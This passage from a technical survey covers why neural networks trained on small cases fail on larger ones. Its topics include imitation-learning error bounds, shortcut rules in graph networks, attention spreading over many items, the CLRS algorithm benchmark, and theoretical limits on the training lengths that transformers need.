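This bound applies to total reward. When a run can only succeed or fail, the same assumptions give p^H again, with p = 1 − ε, because a policy that has made no mistakes is still in the expert's states. Drifting into unfamiliar states therefore can't push the success rate below p^H, provided that ε is measured on the longer cases. If the success rate is lower than predicted from short cases, the policy makes mistakes more often on the longer ones, even before it leaves the expert's path.

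Rajaraman and colleagues also showed that no learning method can avoid the quadratic growth in general for problems with a finite list of states and no known structure. With |S| states and N demonstrations, every method loses on the order of |S|H²/N on some problem, even if it can ask the expert what to do in the states that it reaches itself. This is because some states never come up in training, and nothing learned in other states helps there. Knowing how actions change the state lowers the dependence on the horizon from H² to at most H^1.5.

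A neural network does carry over what it learns from one state to another. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that behaviour cloning can then avoid the quadratic growth if training minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Their proof compares complete runs. Until the first disagreement, the policy and a deterministic expert are in the same states, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is in control. The loss of reward is at most this chance times the largest possible total reward R. With n demonstrations and |Π| policies that the network could represent, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

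8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon does not appear. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, for example, 14,000 demonstrations keep the loss to 1% of R at any horizon. The result holds under four conditions:

- The network can represent the expert's policy exactly.
- The same weights apply at every step. If each step has its own policy, ln|Π| grows with H.
- The total reward has a fixed range. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon.
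- The expert is deterministic. With a randomising expert and a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations required can again grow with H².

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policies lost no more of the normalised reward at long horizons than at short ones. But the loss grew with the horizon in a task where the policy closes a sequence of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences.

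In each of these experiments, the training and test runs had the same horizon. The theorem also assumes this, so it does not guarantee that a policy trained on runs of 100 steps will work for 1,000. It still helps interpret the comparison with a policy trained at the test size. If that policy succeeds at 1,000 steps and one trained at 100 steps fails there, run length alone can't explain the failure.

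The first condition matters most for larger cases, since a network of fixed depth or memory may be able to represent the expert only on small ones. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study the case where no available policy matches the expert exactly. They measure error as a squared distance between the probability distributions of complete runs. In some problems, the best available policy has error ε², but log-loss training selects one whose error grows in proportion to ε²H, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. They also prove that, in the worst case, error grows at this rate for any training objective that adds up separate losses for each step, even with more demonstrations.

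### Faster growth when actions are continuous

Foster and colleagues' result depends on matching the expert's actions exactly, which is possible when the policy picks from a short list. But a steering angle is a real number, so a network's output will almost always be slightly off. The effect of these errors then depends on whether the system shrinks small deviations or enlarges them. A deviation that grows by 5% per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps and 17,000 times as large after 200.

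Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such exponential growth can occur even in stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself. The result covers imitators whose action is a smooth function of the current state, with or without random noise of a fixed kind. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it faces, and the feedback that steadies one system destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but wouldn't match the demonstrations. Any smooth policy that imitates the demonstrations well therefore destabilises at least one of the systems, and its small errors grow.

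In a simulation of a system of this kind, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted so far from the expert that even random actions ended the run closer to it. A diffusion policy, which generates its action by gradually refining random noise, did better, and improved further when it chose four or eight actions at a time.

In *action chunking*, a policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks remove the exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback. During a chunk the policy can't react to its own deviation and amplify it, so the system has time to settle. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses target positions, and a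 separate fast controller moves the arm to them.

If the system is unstable without feedback, no method that learns only from ordinary expert runs can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations, so that the data also include the expert's corrections of small deviations. On a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly collect new expert data. A developer can check for this kind of error by plotting the policy's distance from the expert's run on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a rising straight line.

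### Shortest paths longer than any in training

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, tested whether a network that handles short problems can handle longer ones of the same kind. They trained small transformers to find shortest paths in grid maps with some connections blocked. Each network first learned the maps from ten million random walks, after which it always produced legal paths but never shortest ones. It then trained on shortest paths of up to 20 moves in one map of 2,000 points. Given a start and an end point, it output the whole path as a list of compass directions, with no intermediate reasoning. Any shortest path counted as correct.

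The networks solved more than 90% of problems of up to 20 moves on maps excluded from the shortest-path training. They had seen random walks on these maps but no shortest paths, so they must have learned something more general than a list of routes.

Success on new maps depended mainly on how varied the start and end points in the training data were. With a small, fixed number of training paths, success was 94% when each path connected a different pair of points, and 82% when there were fewer pairs with 32 alternative paths each. Including many different points also worked better than combining a few points in many ways. Success never exceeded 29% when the training pairs used only 4% of the map's points, but it reached 91% when they used 32%.

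A test on mathematical word problems gave a similar ranking. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 1,000 worked solutions in one category. Accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the problems covered as many combinations of operations as possible, but only to 72% when the training set had ten solutions for each of fewer problems.

More varied data did not solve the problem with longer paths. Success fell sharply beyond 20 moves on both the training map and the other maps, regardless of the amount of training data. It also fell even when any legal path to the goal counted as success.

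To find out why, Tong and colleagues cut each long path into two parts of at most 20 moves and gave the network each part as a separate problem. They then split the success rate on whole paths into two terms:

P(whole) = P(whole | both parts) × P(both parts) + P(whole, but not both parts)

| What the network solves | Paths of 21–30 moves | Paths of 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| A single part | 0.920 | 0.893 |
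| Both parts | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| The whole path | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| The whole path, given that it solves both parts | 0.811 | 0.589 |
| The whole path, but not both parts | 0.082 | 0.061 |

If a constant error rate were the only cause, the network would solve the whole path about as often as it solves both parts. For the longer group, that would be 80% of the time, but the network solves the whole path only 53% of the time. Unequal difficulty is also unlikely to explain the gap, because the rate for both parts is almost exactly the square of the rate for one, so failures on the two parts are nearly independent.

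The chance of solving both parts falls by 6% from the shorter group to the longer one, while the chance of solving the whole path when both parts are solved falls by 27%. Tong and colleagues conclude that the main cause is "recursive instability", meaning the network cannot reliably keep applying a rule that works on each part.

The figures are strong evidence against simple accumulation, but weaker evidence that repetition is the cause. A part of a path has a nearer goal and a shorter answer than the whole path. On a 40-move path, the goal starts farther away than any in the shortest-path training, so the network could go wrong before it has repeated anything. Tong and colleagues found that a small classifier could use the network's internal state to predict the remaining distance with up to 86% accuracy on paths of 1 to 20 moves. If the network relies on this signal to choose its direction,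 it may have no usable signal at a distance of 35 moves.

The length of the answer could also be the cause. Because the output contains only directions, the network has to compute its current position from the starting point and every move so far. After the 20th move, this calculation is longer than in any shortest-path example. The random walks were much longer, though, so the network had some training in tracking its position over many moves.

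The last row of the table gives another reason for caution, because it shows that success on the parts is only a rough guide to what the network does on the whole path. In the shorter group, the network failed on at least one part in 15.4% of cases but still solved the whole path in more than half of those, perhaps by taking a different shortest path that avoided the difficult part.

The types of error also change with length. For paths of 10 to 20 moves, 80% of the failures were legal routes to the goal that were too long, and 20% missed the goal. For paths of 40 to 50 moves, 49% of the failures missed the goal, 45% were too long and 6% contained an illegal move. A network that had lost track of its position would probably make illegal moves more often than this, so the goal's distance or a tendency to stop too early is a somewhat more plausible explanation.

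### Longer training paths, reinforcement learning and repeated sampling

Adding a few longer paths of 32 or 34 moves to the training data raised success on test paths of 30 moves to nearly 90%, though the added paths made up only about 1% of the data. Adding paths of 22 or 24 moves helped little, even when they made up 12% of the data, and adding paths of 80 moves made the results worse. Tong and colleagues compare the effect to that of a curriculum, a training schedule that moves from smaller to larger cases.

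This result is hard to explain by accumulated small errors, because there is no obvious reason why training on 32-move paths should reduce the error rate per step so much more than training on 24-move paths. The result fits better with a rule that works only up to roughly the longest distance in training. The network evidently has the capacity to solve 30-move paths, but once the training data include 32-move paths, a 30-move test no longer measures generalisation to greater lengths.

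Reinforcement learning did not extend the range. Tong and colleagues took a partly trained network and rewarded it for each correct shortest path, using the same training problems as before. The results stayed stable over 20 passes through the data, whereas continued imitation eventually made the network worse. But reinforcement learning never did better than the best imitation-trained network, and it led to nearly the same types of error on long paths. Reinforcement learning trains a network on its own attempts, so it should help if the main problem were a lack of practice in states that the expert never visits. However, the training problems still had at most 20 moves, so the experiment does not show whether rewards on longer problems would help.

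Sampling ten paths for each problem and keeping the shortest raised success at every length, but success still fell steeply as paths got longer. If failures were independent random slips, at least one of the ten paths would be correct 97% of the time, even at a success rate of 30% per attempt. The continuing decline suggests that the network tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. This evidence is weaker because Tong and colleagues don't specify that they discard paths that miss the goal, so a path that stops too early could be chosen over a correct one because it is shorter.

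The position of the first wrong move could help separate the remaining explanations. On a 40-move path, slips at a constant rate would be as likely at move 5 as at move 35. If the network has trouble with distant goals, most first errors would come in the first 20 moves, while the goal is still more than 20 moves away. Most would come in the last 20 if the trouble is with long answers. A developer could also stop the network every ten moves and enter its current position as a new starting point. This keeps each answer short but leaves the goal just as far away, so if the success rate recovers, the long answer was the problem.

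## Finding out whether a network has learned a rule that holds only for small cases

A network can answer small cases perfectly and still get large ones wrong, even if no errors build up. Many rules give the same answers on small cases, and training favours the correct one only if the data distinguish it from the others. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that works at the training sizes but not at every size. To detect one, a developer can look for a property that changes as cases grow, then vary only that property.

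### A network that counts edges

Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, give an example simple enough to work out by hand. The task is to count the edges of a graph, using a graph neural network with a single round and no non-linear step. Every node starts with the value 1. It multiplies its own value by a weight w₁ and each neighbour's value by a weight w₂, then adds everything up together with a constant b. The network's output is the total over all nodes. Each edge has two ends, so for a graph with n nodes and m edges the output is

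n(w₁ + b) + 2m·w₂

With w₁ + b = 0 and w₂ = 1/2, this equals m for every graph. But suppose that every node in the training graphs has exactly four neighbours, so that m = 2n. The output is then correct whenever

(w₁ + b) + 4w₂ = 2

Infinitely many weights satisfy this equation. With w₂ = 0 and w₁ + b = 2, for example, the network ignores the edges and outputs twice the number of nodes. It is correct on all the training graphs, and on a graph with a million nodes if each has four neighbours. On a graph with 1,000 nodes and 20 neighbours each, it outputs 2,000 instead of the correct 10,000.

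Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves to the solution nearest its starting point. From a random start, it has zero probability of reaching the correct solution. If all three weights start at zero, training ends at w₁ = b = 1/9 and w₂ = 4/9, and the network counts about 9,111 edges in the same graph. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights, so the usual penalty on squared weights does not lead to the correct rule. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights would favour the correct rule here, because the nodes have more than one neighbour on average. Adding training graphs with a different ratio of nodes to edges removes the ambiguity, but adding larger graphs with the same ratio does not.

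### Neighbourhoods that do not occur in small graphs

Yehudai and colleagues extend the argument to deeper networks by describing the information about its surroundings that can reach a node. If all nodes start out alike, this information is the node's number of neighbours, or *degree*, after one round. After two rounds, it also includes how many of those neighbours have each degree. A node's *d-pattern* is the information available to it after d rounds. Nodes with the same d-pattern always get the same output from a network with d rounds. With two extra layers, a network can be built to produce any chosen output for each d-pattern in a finite list.

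The training data don't determine a network's output for patterns that never occur in them. Yehudai and colleagues prove that if every large graph contains a pattern missing from the small ones, some network solves the task perfectly on the small graphs but is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount on all the large ones. This holds for any graph-level prediction task that a network with d rounds can solve, and the network that fails needs at most three more layers.

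The theorem shows only that such networks exist, so the researchers tested which solutions training finds. They labelled random graphs with the output of a fixed "teacher" network, then trained a "student" of the same design on graphs with 40 to 50 nodes. Because the student could copy the teacher exactly, a rule that works at every size was available. The student's error was effectively zero on new small graphs, but it grew with the size of the graph when any two nodes had a fixed 30% chance of being connected. When the researchers lowered this chance on larger graphs to keep the average degree constant, the student did much better.

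They also kept the test graphs at 100 nodes and varied only the probability of a connection. The error was lowest at 15%, where the average degree is about 15, close to the 12 to 15 of the training graphs. This test is useful for any graph network. If the error depends on degree when size is fixed, but hardly on size when degree is fixed, the local patterns are probably the cause.

Comparing the patterns in small and large graphs is a less reliable test. In three social-network datasets, the patterns hardly overlapped, and accuracy was 7 to 15 percentage points lower on the large graphs. In four molecular datasets, the patterns were more similar, but accuracy still fell by nearly 10 points in two of them and did not fall in the other two. A developer can use a mismatch as a warning, but a good match does not rule out failure.

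### Attention that spreads over more items

Attention can fail in a similar way, because its weights must sum to one however many items there are. Suppose one of n items is relevant, and its score is higher than every other item's by D. Attention gives each item a weight proportional to the exponential of its score. If the other items all have score s, the relevant item gets the weight

e^(s+D) / (e^(s+D) + (n − 1)e^s) = e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

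For D = 5, the relevant item's weight is 0.89 among 20 items, 0.13 among 1,000 and 0.015 among 10,000. At 10,000 items, the result is almost entirely an average of irrelevant items, although the relevant one still has the highest score. To keep a weight of 0.89, D would have to rise to 9.0 for 1,000 items and 11.3 for 10,000. D cannot keep growing, because a network with fixed parameters and inputs in a fixed range has bounded scores. This spreading of weight is harmful when the answer depends on one item or a few, such as the next stop on a route, but it is appropriate when the task is to average over all items.

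*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) measured the effect with the card game SET. Three cards form a set if each of their four attributes, such as colour, is either the same on all three or different on all three. Given one card, the network had to decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with it. There are 28 pairs with 8 cards on the table, and 66,066 with 364. Networks trained with 8 cards averaged 72% accuracy with 364 cards. When Mohsenvand multiplied the scores the networks gave to pairs by 2, 4 and 8, without any retraining, accuracy rose to 83%, 99% and 99.7%. The networks had therefore learned to score the pairs correctly, and their failures came from how attention combined the scores.

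Multiplying the scores sharpens attention, and judging by the formula, the multiplier should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of items. In a version of the card task with weights set by hand, a fixed multiplier tuned for 8 cards failed with 48 or more, while one that grew logarithmically gave the right answer in every test up to 364 cards. The sharpest possible attention uses only the item or items with the highest score.

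Sharpening attention cannot help if the wrong item has the highest score. When items have random priorities between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the top two is about 0.06 among 16 items and 0.0002 among 4,096. Mohsenvand found that networks trained to pick the highest priority had scoring errors of a few thousandths, which rarely change which item scores highest among 16 but often do among 4,096. A developer can tell the two failures apart by checking which item scores highest in the failed cases, since it will be the right item if attention has spread too far and a close competitor if the scores are not precise enough.

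Mohsenvand addresses imprecise scores by comparing the priorities directly inside the layer and counting how many items outrank each one. Networks of this kind trained on at most 16 items were right on at least 99.95% of sets with up to 16,384 items. The accuracy of a version trained with a soft count fell to 42% at 4,096 items, but the same weights with a hard count were right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size. The layer keeps a state for every pair of items, and its computation per pass grows with the cube of the number of items, so ten times as many items take about a thousand times as much computation.

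### Positions outside the training range

Attention and graph networks have no built-in way to represent the order of their inputs, so developers often add a code for each item's position. If the code is the item's index, a network trained on 16-item problems has never received the code for a 17th item. If each position instead has its own learned vector, the 17th vector still has its random starting values.

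Spacing the codes evenly between 0 and 1 keeps them in a fixed range but changes the gaps between them. Neighbouring codes are 0.067 apart with 16 items and 0.016 apart with 64, so a network that learned to recognise neighbours by their distance may no longer find them.

A developer can test for both problems without using larger cases. With index codes, they can give ten items the positions 51 to 60 instead of 1 to 10. With evenly spaced codes, they can give 16 items the spacing they would have among 64. If accuracy falls, the position codes cause at least part of the failure. If the order of the items has no meaning, the developer can remove the codes. Otherwise, links between neighbouring items can represent the order, as in one of the sorting networks described below.

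### The CLRS benchmark

Much of the research on learned algorithms uses the CLRS benchmark, which Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues introduced in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022). CLRS stands for Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the standard textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. The benchmark contains 30 algorithms from the book, for tasks such as sorting, searching and finding shortest paths. For each run of an algorithm, the data include the input, the output and *hints*, which are snapshots of the algorithm's state after each step. A network applies the same update repeatedly and can be trained to predict the hints as well as the output.

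In the standard setting, each network trains on 1,000 runs with 16 nodes and is tested on 64, where a node might be an element of a list or a point in a graph. One of the five original networks scored above 90% on nearly all algorithms at 16 nodes but averaged 45% at 64. The best of the five averaged 51% at 64. The networks ran for as many steps as the real algorithm, so a lack of computing steps does not explain the drop. Model selection may explain part of it, since Veličković and colleagues used scores on new 16-node cases to decide when to stop training.

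Scores at 64 nodes are now far higher. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reports an average of 96.6% with networks that keep a state for every pair of nodes, and a single network by Mohsenvand, trained on all 30 tasks at once, averages 97.2%. Mohsenvand used no hints, and Yu and colleagues found that their networks generally did better without them at sizes up to 256, although earlier researchers had considered hints essential for larger cases. These scores do not show that the networks carry out the textbook algorithms. In one task, the internal states that Yu and colleagues examined matched the algorithm's steps, but they caution that even this does not establish that the network follows it.

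### Sorting that finishes too early

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, tested whether the benchmark's standard network performs insertion sort when trained on that algorithm's hints. Insertion sort moves one element at a time left past all larger elements, so the list is usually not in order until the end. After each step, they passed the network's internal state to the part that normally produces the final answer. If the network followed the algorithm, this answer would not be a sorted list until the last steps.

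The test used 64 lists of 16 numbers. The network's state gave a sorted list for 13 of them after three steps, for 32 after four steps and for 52 after ten. The real algorithm finished none of the lists before step 14. The network predicted the hints poorly, and its error on them hardly fell during training. The training curves cover only 1,000 updates, compared with 10,000 for the benchmark's original networks, so longer training might improve the hint predictions.

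The early answers show that the network was not doing insertion sort, but they don't prove that the method it used fails on longer lists. Every element in this network exchanges information with every other, so the network could place each element by counting how many others are smaller, which is correct at any length. Stronger evidence of a shortcut comes from the benchmark results, where a network of the same general kind averaged only 12% on sorting tasks with 64 elements.

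Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network that has to follow the algorithm more closely. It links each element only to its two neighbours and receives the result of each comparison as an input. After every step, it rounds each element's state to one of six roles, such as "the element being moved", so small errors cannot accumulate. An extra node collects information from the whole list and signals when an element has reached its place. After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network correctly sorted every test list of 64 or 128 numbers.

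This success required a lot of knowledge about the algorithm. When the researchers did not train the extra node directly to recognise the end of an insertion, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16. The result also may not extend to much longer lists, because the extra node attends to every link in the list (30 at length 16 and 254 at length 128) and its attention could be spread too thinly.

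### Graph search that marks nodes too early

A network that predicts every hint correctly may still have learned a shortcut. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained networks on breadth-first search, which starts at one node, marks its neighbours as reached, then marks their neighbours, and so on. A node ten edges from the start should be marked at step ten. Each network kept an internal state for each node from step to step and also received the node's degree as an input. The 6,000 training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes and came from SALSA-CLRS, a version of the CLRS benchmark designed for larger graphs.

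The researchers trained 23 networks that differed only in their random seeds, then tested them on chains of groups, each with 16 nodes all linked to each other. The longest chains had 64 groups. On these graphs, 17 networks made no errors. The other six were correct for a number of steps, then marked nodes as reached long before the search could have reached them. Each of the six marked between 22% and 92% of nodes too early. All six had predicted every hint correctly on all 6,000 training graphs.

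To find the cause, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi changed one thing at a time in the trained networks.

- **Depth.** All 23 networks were perfect on mazes about 400 steps deep, where nodes have few neighbours. The six were also perfect on chains of 64 smaller groups, so long searches alone did not cause the failure.
- **Degree.** When the researchers fixed the degree input at a typical value, all six networks became perfect on every test set. When they set it to a high value in a maze that the networks normally solved, all six failed.
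- **Memory.** Clearing the internal state every four steps, while keeping the list of reached nodes, repaired five of the six. The error was therefore building up in the state.

In the training graphs, 99% of nodes had at most 11 neighbours, while every node in the test chains had at least 15. Having many neighbours pushed the internal state slightly towards "reached" at every step. Training did not penalise this, because almost every node in a small graph has been reached after five steps.

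| Version of the network | Perfect on both sets of long, dense chains |
|---|---|
| Degree as an input, neighbours' states averaged | 17 of 23 |
| No degree input, neighbours' states averaged | 23 of 23 |
| No degree input, neighbours' states added up | 8 of 23 |
| Degree as an input, 200 dense graphs added to the training data | 23 of 23 |

The problem returns when a network adds up the neighbours' states, because the sum grows with the number of neighbours even when the network doesn't receive that number directly. Some networks that did this marked nodes too early, and others marked them too late or never.

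Some of SALSA-CLRS's own networks also marked nodes too early, although they use neither the degree nor a sum. Among the networks that fitted small graphs well, 3 of 7 with one design failed this way, as did 1 of 10 with another and none of 8 with a third. Each failing network went wrong at nearly the same step on sparse mazes as on dense chains, so degree was not the trigger. The researchers did not identify the mechanism. The failure began at step 18 or later, by which point the search has ended on most of the benchmark's graphs. Of the benchmark's test sets that the researchers examined, only one showed the failure, and only in a single network.

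Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend comparing the range of every input and every sum between the training and test cases, and testing on graphs that are deep as well as dense. Their experiments cover only one algorithm, so the failure rates may not apply to other algorithms.

### When training on small graphs guarantees the right rule

Under some conditions, low error on a few small graphs guarantees good results on graphs of any size. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source to every other node. Each node stores the length of the best route found so far, starting with 0 at the source and a very large number elsewhere. At each step, a node adds each neighbour's stored distance to the length of the connecting edge, then keeps the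 smallest of these sums and its own stored distance. After K steps, the distances are correct for all routes of at most K edges.

A graph neural network that combines messages by taking their minimum can reproduce this exactly. The simplest version has one round and five weights. Apart from a non-linear function that can cut values off at zero, it computes

p × (stored distance) + q × (edge length) + r

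for each neighbour and takes the minimum. The numbers p, q and r depend on the five weights, and the algorithm requires p = q = 1 and r = 0. Nerem and colleagues use eight training graphs with one or two edges each. In four of them, the stored distance is zero and the edge length varies, which determines q and r. In the other four, the edge length is zero and the stored distance varies, which determines p. If the error at every node of these graphs is below ε/20, the network's output on any graph is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the correct distance, plus or minus ε.

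The edge counter failed because its training graphs gave only one equation for two unknowns, whereas the training graphs here determine every unknown. The minimum also comes from a single neighbour, so it does not grow just because a node has more neighbours. Building the minimum into the network fits a more general suggestion in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that networks extrapolate better when their design or input features already contain the task's non-linear steps.

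Larger networks have many spare weights, which could create exceptions to the rule for patterns that never occur in training. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a penalty for every non-zero weight. They prove that fitting their training graphs requires a minimum number of non-zero weights, and that the true algorithm needs no more. For two steps of the algorithm, in a network with two rounds and two-layer subnetworks, the minimum is ten. If a network's total of error and penalty is close enough to the lowest possible, it has no weights left over for exceptions, and its relative error is small on every graph.

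Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of non-zero weights directly, so in their experiments the researchers penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. They trained networks to perform two steps of the algorithm, then tested them on random graphs with an average of five neighbours per node. They ran each network three times in a row to compute six steps.

| Nodes in test graph | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, with penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, with penalty |
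|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.088 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.004 |

The figures are average relative errors. Adding nodes made little difference to the two-step results, even without the penalty. Repeating the network increased the error three- to fivefold without the penalty and hardly at all with it. A test that only added nodes would have missed most of the difference between the two networks.

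*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to a penalty that gradient descent can minimise, using only K + 1 training graphs for K steps. However, the edge lengths in those graphs and the strength of the penalty must grow exponentially with K, which may rule out the method for long searches.

Wittig and colleagues also prove a more general result for networks that combine messages by a mean, a minimum, a maximum or a suitably scaled sum. It requires a finite training set that contains a close match for every possible graph, whatever its size. If neither the correct answer nor the network's output changes much between similar graphs, a small training error implies a small error on every graph. The result doesn't cover plain sums, because node degrees can grow without limit and no finite training set can then contain a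 close match for every graph. This fits the failures of the graph-search networks that summed neighbours' states.

These theorems assume a sufficiently low training loss and do not guarantee that gradient descent reaches it. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that training can recover some graph algorithms exactly, but only for infinitely wide networks trained on the algorithms' individual instructions.

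Sometimes a developer can instead verify a network after training. Mohsenvand trained layers to work out who is whose ancestor from at most 16 statements about family relations. A separate language model reads the statements. The layers pass on only yes-or-no values, so each layer can be written as a finite table. Using two finite checks on the weights, Mohsenvand proved that all 23 layers that had learned the task were correct for any number of statements, provided the language model reads the statements correctly and nobody in the family tree is their own ancestor.

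## Choosing which sizes to train on

As the edge-counting network showed, many rules can fit the same small cases. Even training on every case up to some size leads to the right rule only if the learning method happens to be biased toward it.

A policy can sometimes learn to handle large problems from small ones, as long as the small ones vary the property that causes failures at large sizes. Suppose a warehouse robot that can take 60 steps on a full battery has to visit a list of shelves and return to its charger. Policy A goes to the charger when the remaining charge is just enough to get there, then resumes its round. Policy B never checks the battery. If the robot starts fully charged, the two policies make the same moves on every round of at most 60 steps. Training on more of these rounds would not distinguish them, and a learner that prefers simple rules would choose B. On a 61-step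 round, B stops one step short of the charger. A single longer round in training would therefore rule B out, but so would a 40-step round that starts with a half-empty battery.

### Short programs and the rules that transformers prefer

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to predict which rule a transformer will learn. It uses a restricted version of RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers can compute. A RASP program is a fixed list of operations without loops or branches. Each operation either applies the same function at every position or gathers information from earlier positions, as attention does. The restricted version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that seem hard to learn. For example, a RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't calculate the middle of the input.

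According to their conjecture, a transformer that has learned a task almost perfectly on short inputs will probably extend to longer ones under three conditions:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes the solution.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The third condition rules out cases like policy B.

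Zhou and colleagues tested the conjecture by training transformers from scratch on seven tasks. Four of the tasks have short programs, and the networks extended to longer inputs on all four. Networks trained to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect up to 150, the longest length tested. Networks trained to copy up to 40 distinct symbols could copy 50. A network only has to look up the symbol it last wrote in the input and write the one that follows. This method fails when symbols repeat, and networks trained to copy strings made from only two different symbols did not extend to longer strings. Networks also failed to extend on addition and parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones). Accuracy was no better than chance on inputs at least five symbols longer than those in training.

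In the counting task, networks trained on every length up to a maximum generalised to longer sequences, but those trained on a single length did not generalise at all.

Addition has a less obvious measure of size, the number of digits through which a carry passes. Networks first trained on random numbers of various lengths, which produce very few long carries. With extra labels to mark matching digits, they learned to add random numbers longer than those in training, but they failed on longer versions of sums like 381 + 619, where the carry runs through every digit. Zhou and colleagues then chose the carry length uniformly at random for each training sum, and the networks learned to do these longer sums too.

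The conjecture is unproven, and a researcher who finds no short program may have missed one. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises another doubt. A large transformer with random starting weights probably mixes many computations together, so training may not easily find a short program even if one exists.

### Whether a sufficient training length can be calculated

Later researchers formalised the conjecture using C-RASP, a related language based on counting. A C-RASP program counts how many symbols so far meet some condition and compares the counts. For example, it can check that brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep by checking that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones always stays between zero and four, and is zero at the end. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learner eventually generalises to every length on exactly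 the tasks that C-RASP can express. Their proof does not specify how long the training inputs must be.

In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (March 2026), Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute that length, or even an upper bound on it, for programs with just two levels of counting. To define the length, take all programs up to a certain size. Any two that behave differently have a shortest input on which they differ, and the required length L is the length of the longest of these inputs. A learner that sees the correct answer for every input up to length L can eliminate every wrong program. L always exists, because there are only finitely many programs of a given size.

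The proof uses equations with whole-number solutions, such as x² + y² = z². The number of times each letter occurs in the input represents the value of a variable. A program can check a sum by comparing counts, and a product by requiring repeated blocks of equal length. So for any polynomial equation, we can write a program that accepts only inputs that encode a solution. This program differs from one that rejects everything only if the equation has a solution. If L were computable, we could find out whether the equation has a solution by trying every input up to length L. Matiyasevich proved in his answer to Hilbert's tenth problem that no algorithm can determine this for all equations, so L cannot be computable.

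This result applies to transformers that round numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention. If they also round inside attention, a computable bound exists, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network. Some rules do need inputs that long. For example, on every input shorter than 1,048,576 symbols, a rule that answers yes once the input contains 2^20 copies of a letter gives the same answer as a rule that always answers no.

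Both results describe the worst case over all programs or networks of a given size, so a particular task, such as sorting, may need only short examples. The proofs also assume a learner that is given every input up to the chosen length and fits them all perfectly. Yang and colleagues argue that gradient descent on less data faces at least as hard a problem. That is true of guarantees, but gradient descent can still find the right rule because it happens to be biased towards it. The theorem rules out a general formula for calculating a sufficient training length from a network's size, but a network may still succeed on a given task, and developers have to test whether it does.

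### Longer examples or more of them

A developer with a limited budget also has to choose between many short examples and fewer long ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (October 2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, proved generalisation bounds that depend on both the number and the length of examples. One of their test tasks shows why length matters. The network reads a string and reports whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have occurred. If every letter is equally likely, a random string of length 15 has about a three-in-a-million chance of containing them all, so even a large training set may not include a single string where the answer is yes. The chance rises to 60% for strings of length 50 and 98% for strings of length 100.

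The general bound covers transformers that have no position codes and round every number to a fixed precision. Such a network behaves like a machine that moves through a finite list of states and never returns to one it has left. Henry and colleagues build a similar machine that compares the trained network with the correct rule, and they calculate a limit C on how many times it can change state. Suppose the training set has N random strings of up to K letters from an alphabet of s letters. With high probability, the network's error rate on random strings up to any longer limit is then at most

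s/(s − 1) × B / (N × a(K))

Here B grows with the size of both the trained network and the correct rule, and a(K) is the chance that an event with probability 1/s happens at least C times in K trials. If K is less than C, then a(K) is zero and no number of examples gives a guarantee. With two letters and C = 10, a(K) is 0.1% for K = 10, 59% for K = 20 and almost 100% for K = 40. Doubling the maximum length from 10 to 20 therefore cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600, while doubling the length again to 40 reduces that number by less than half.

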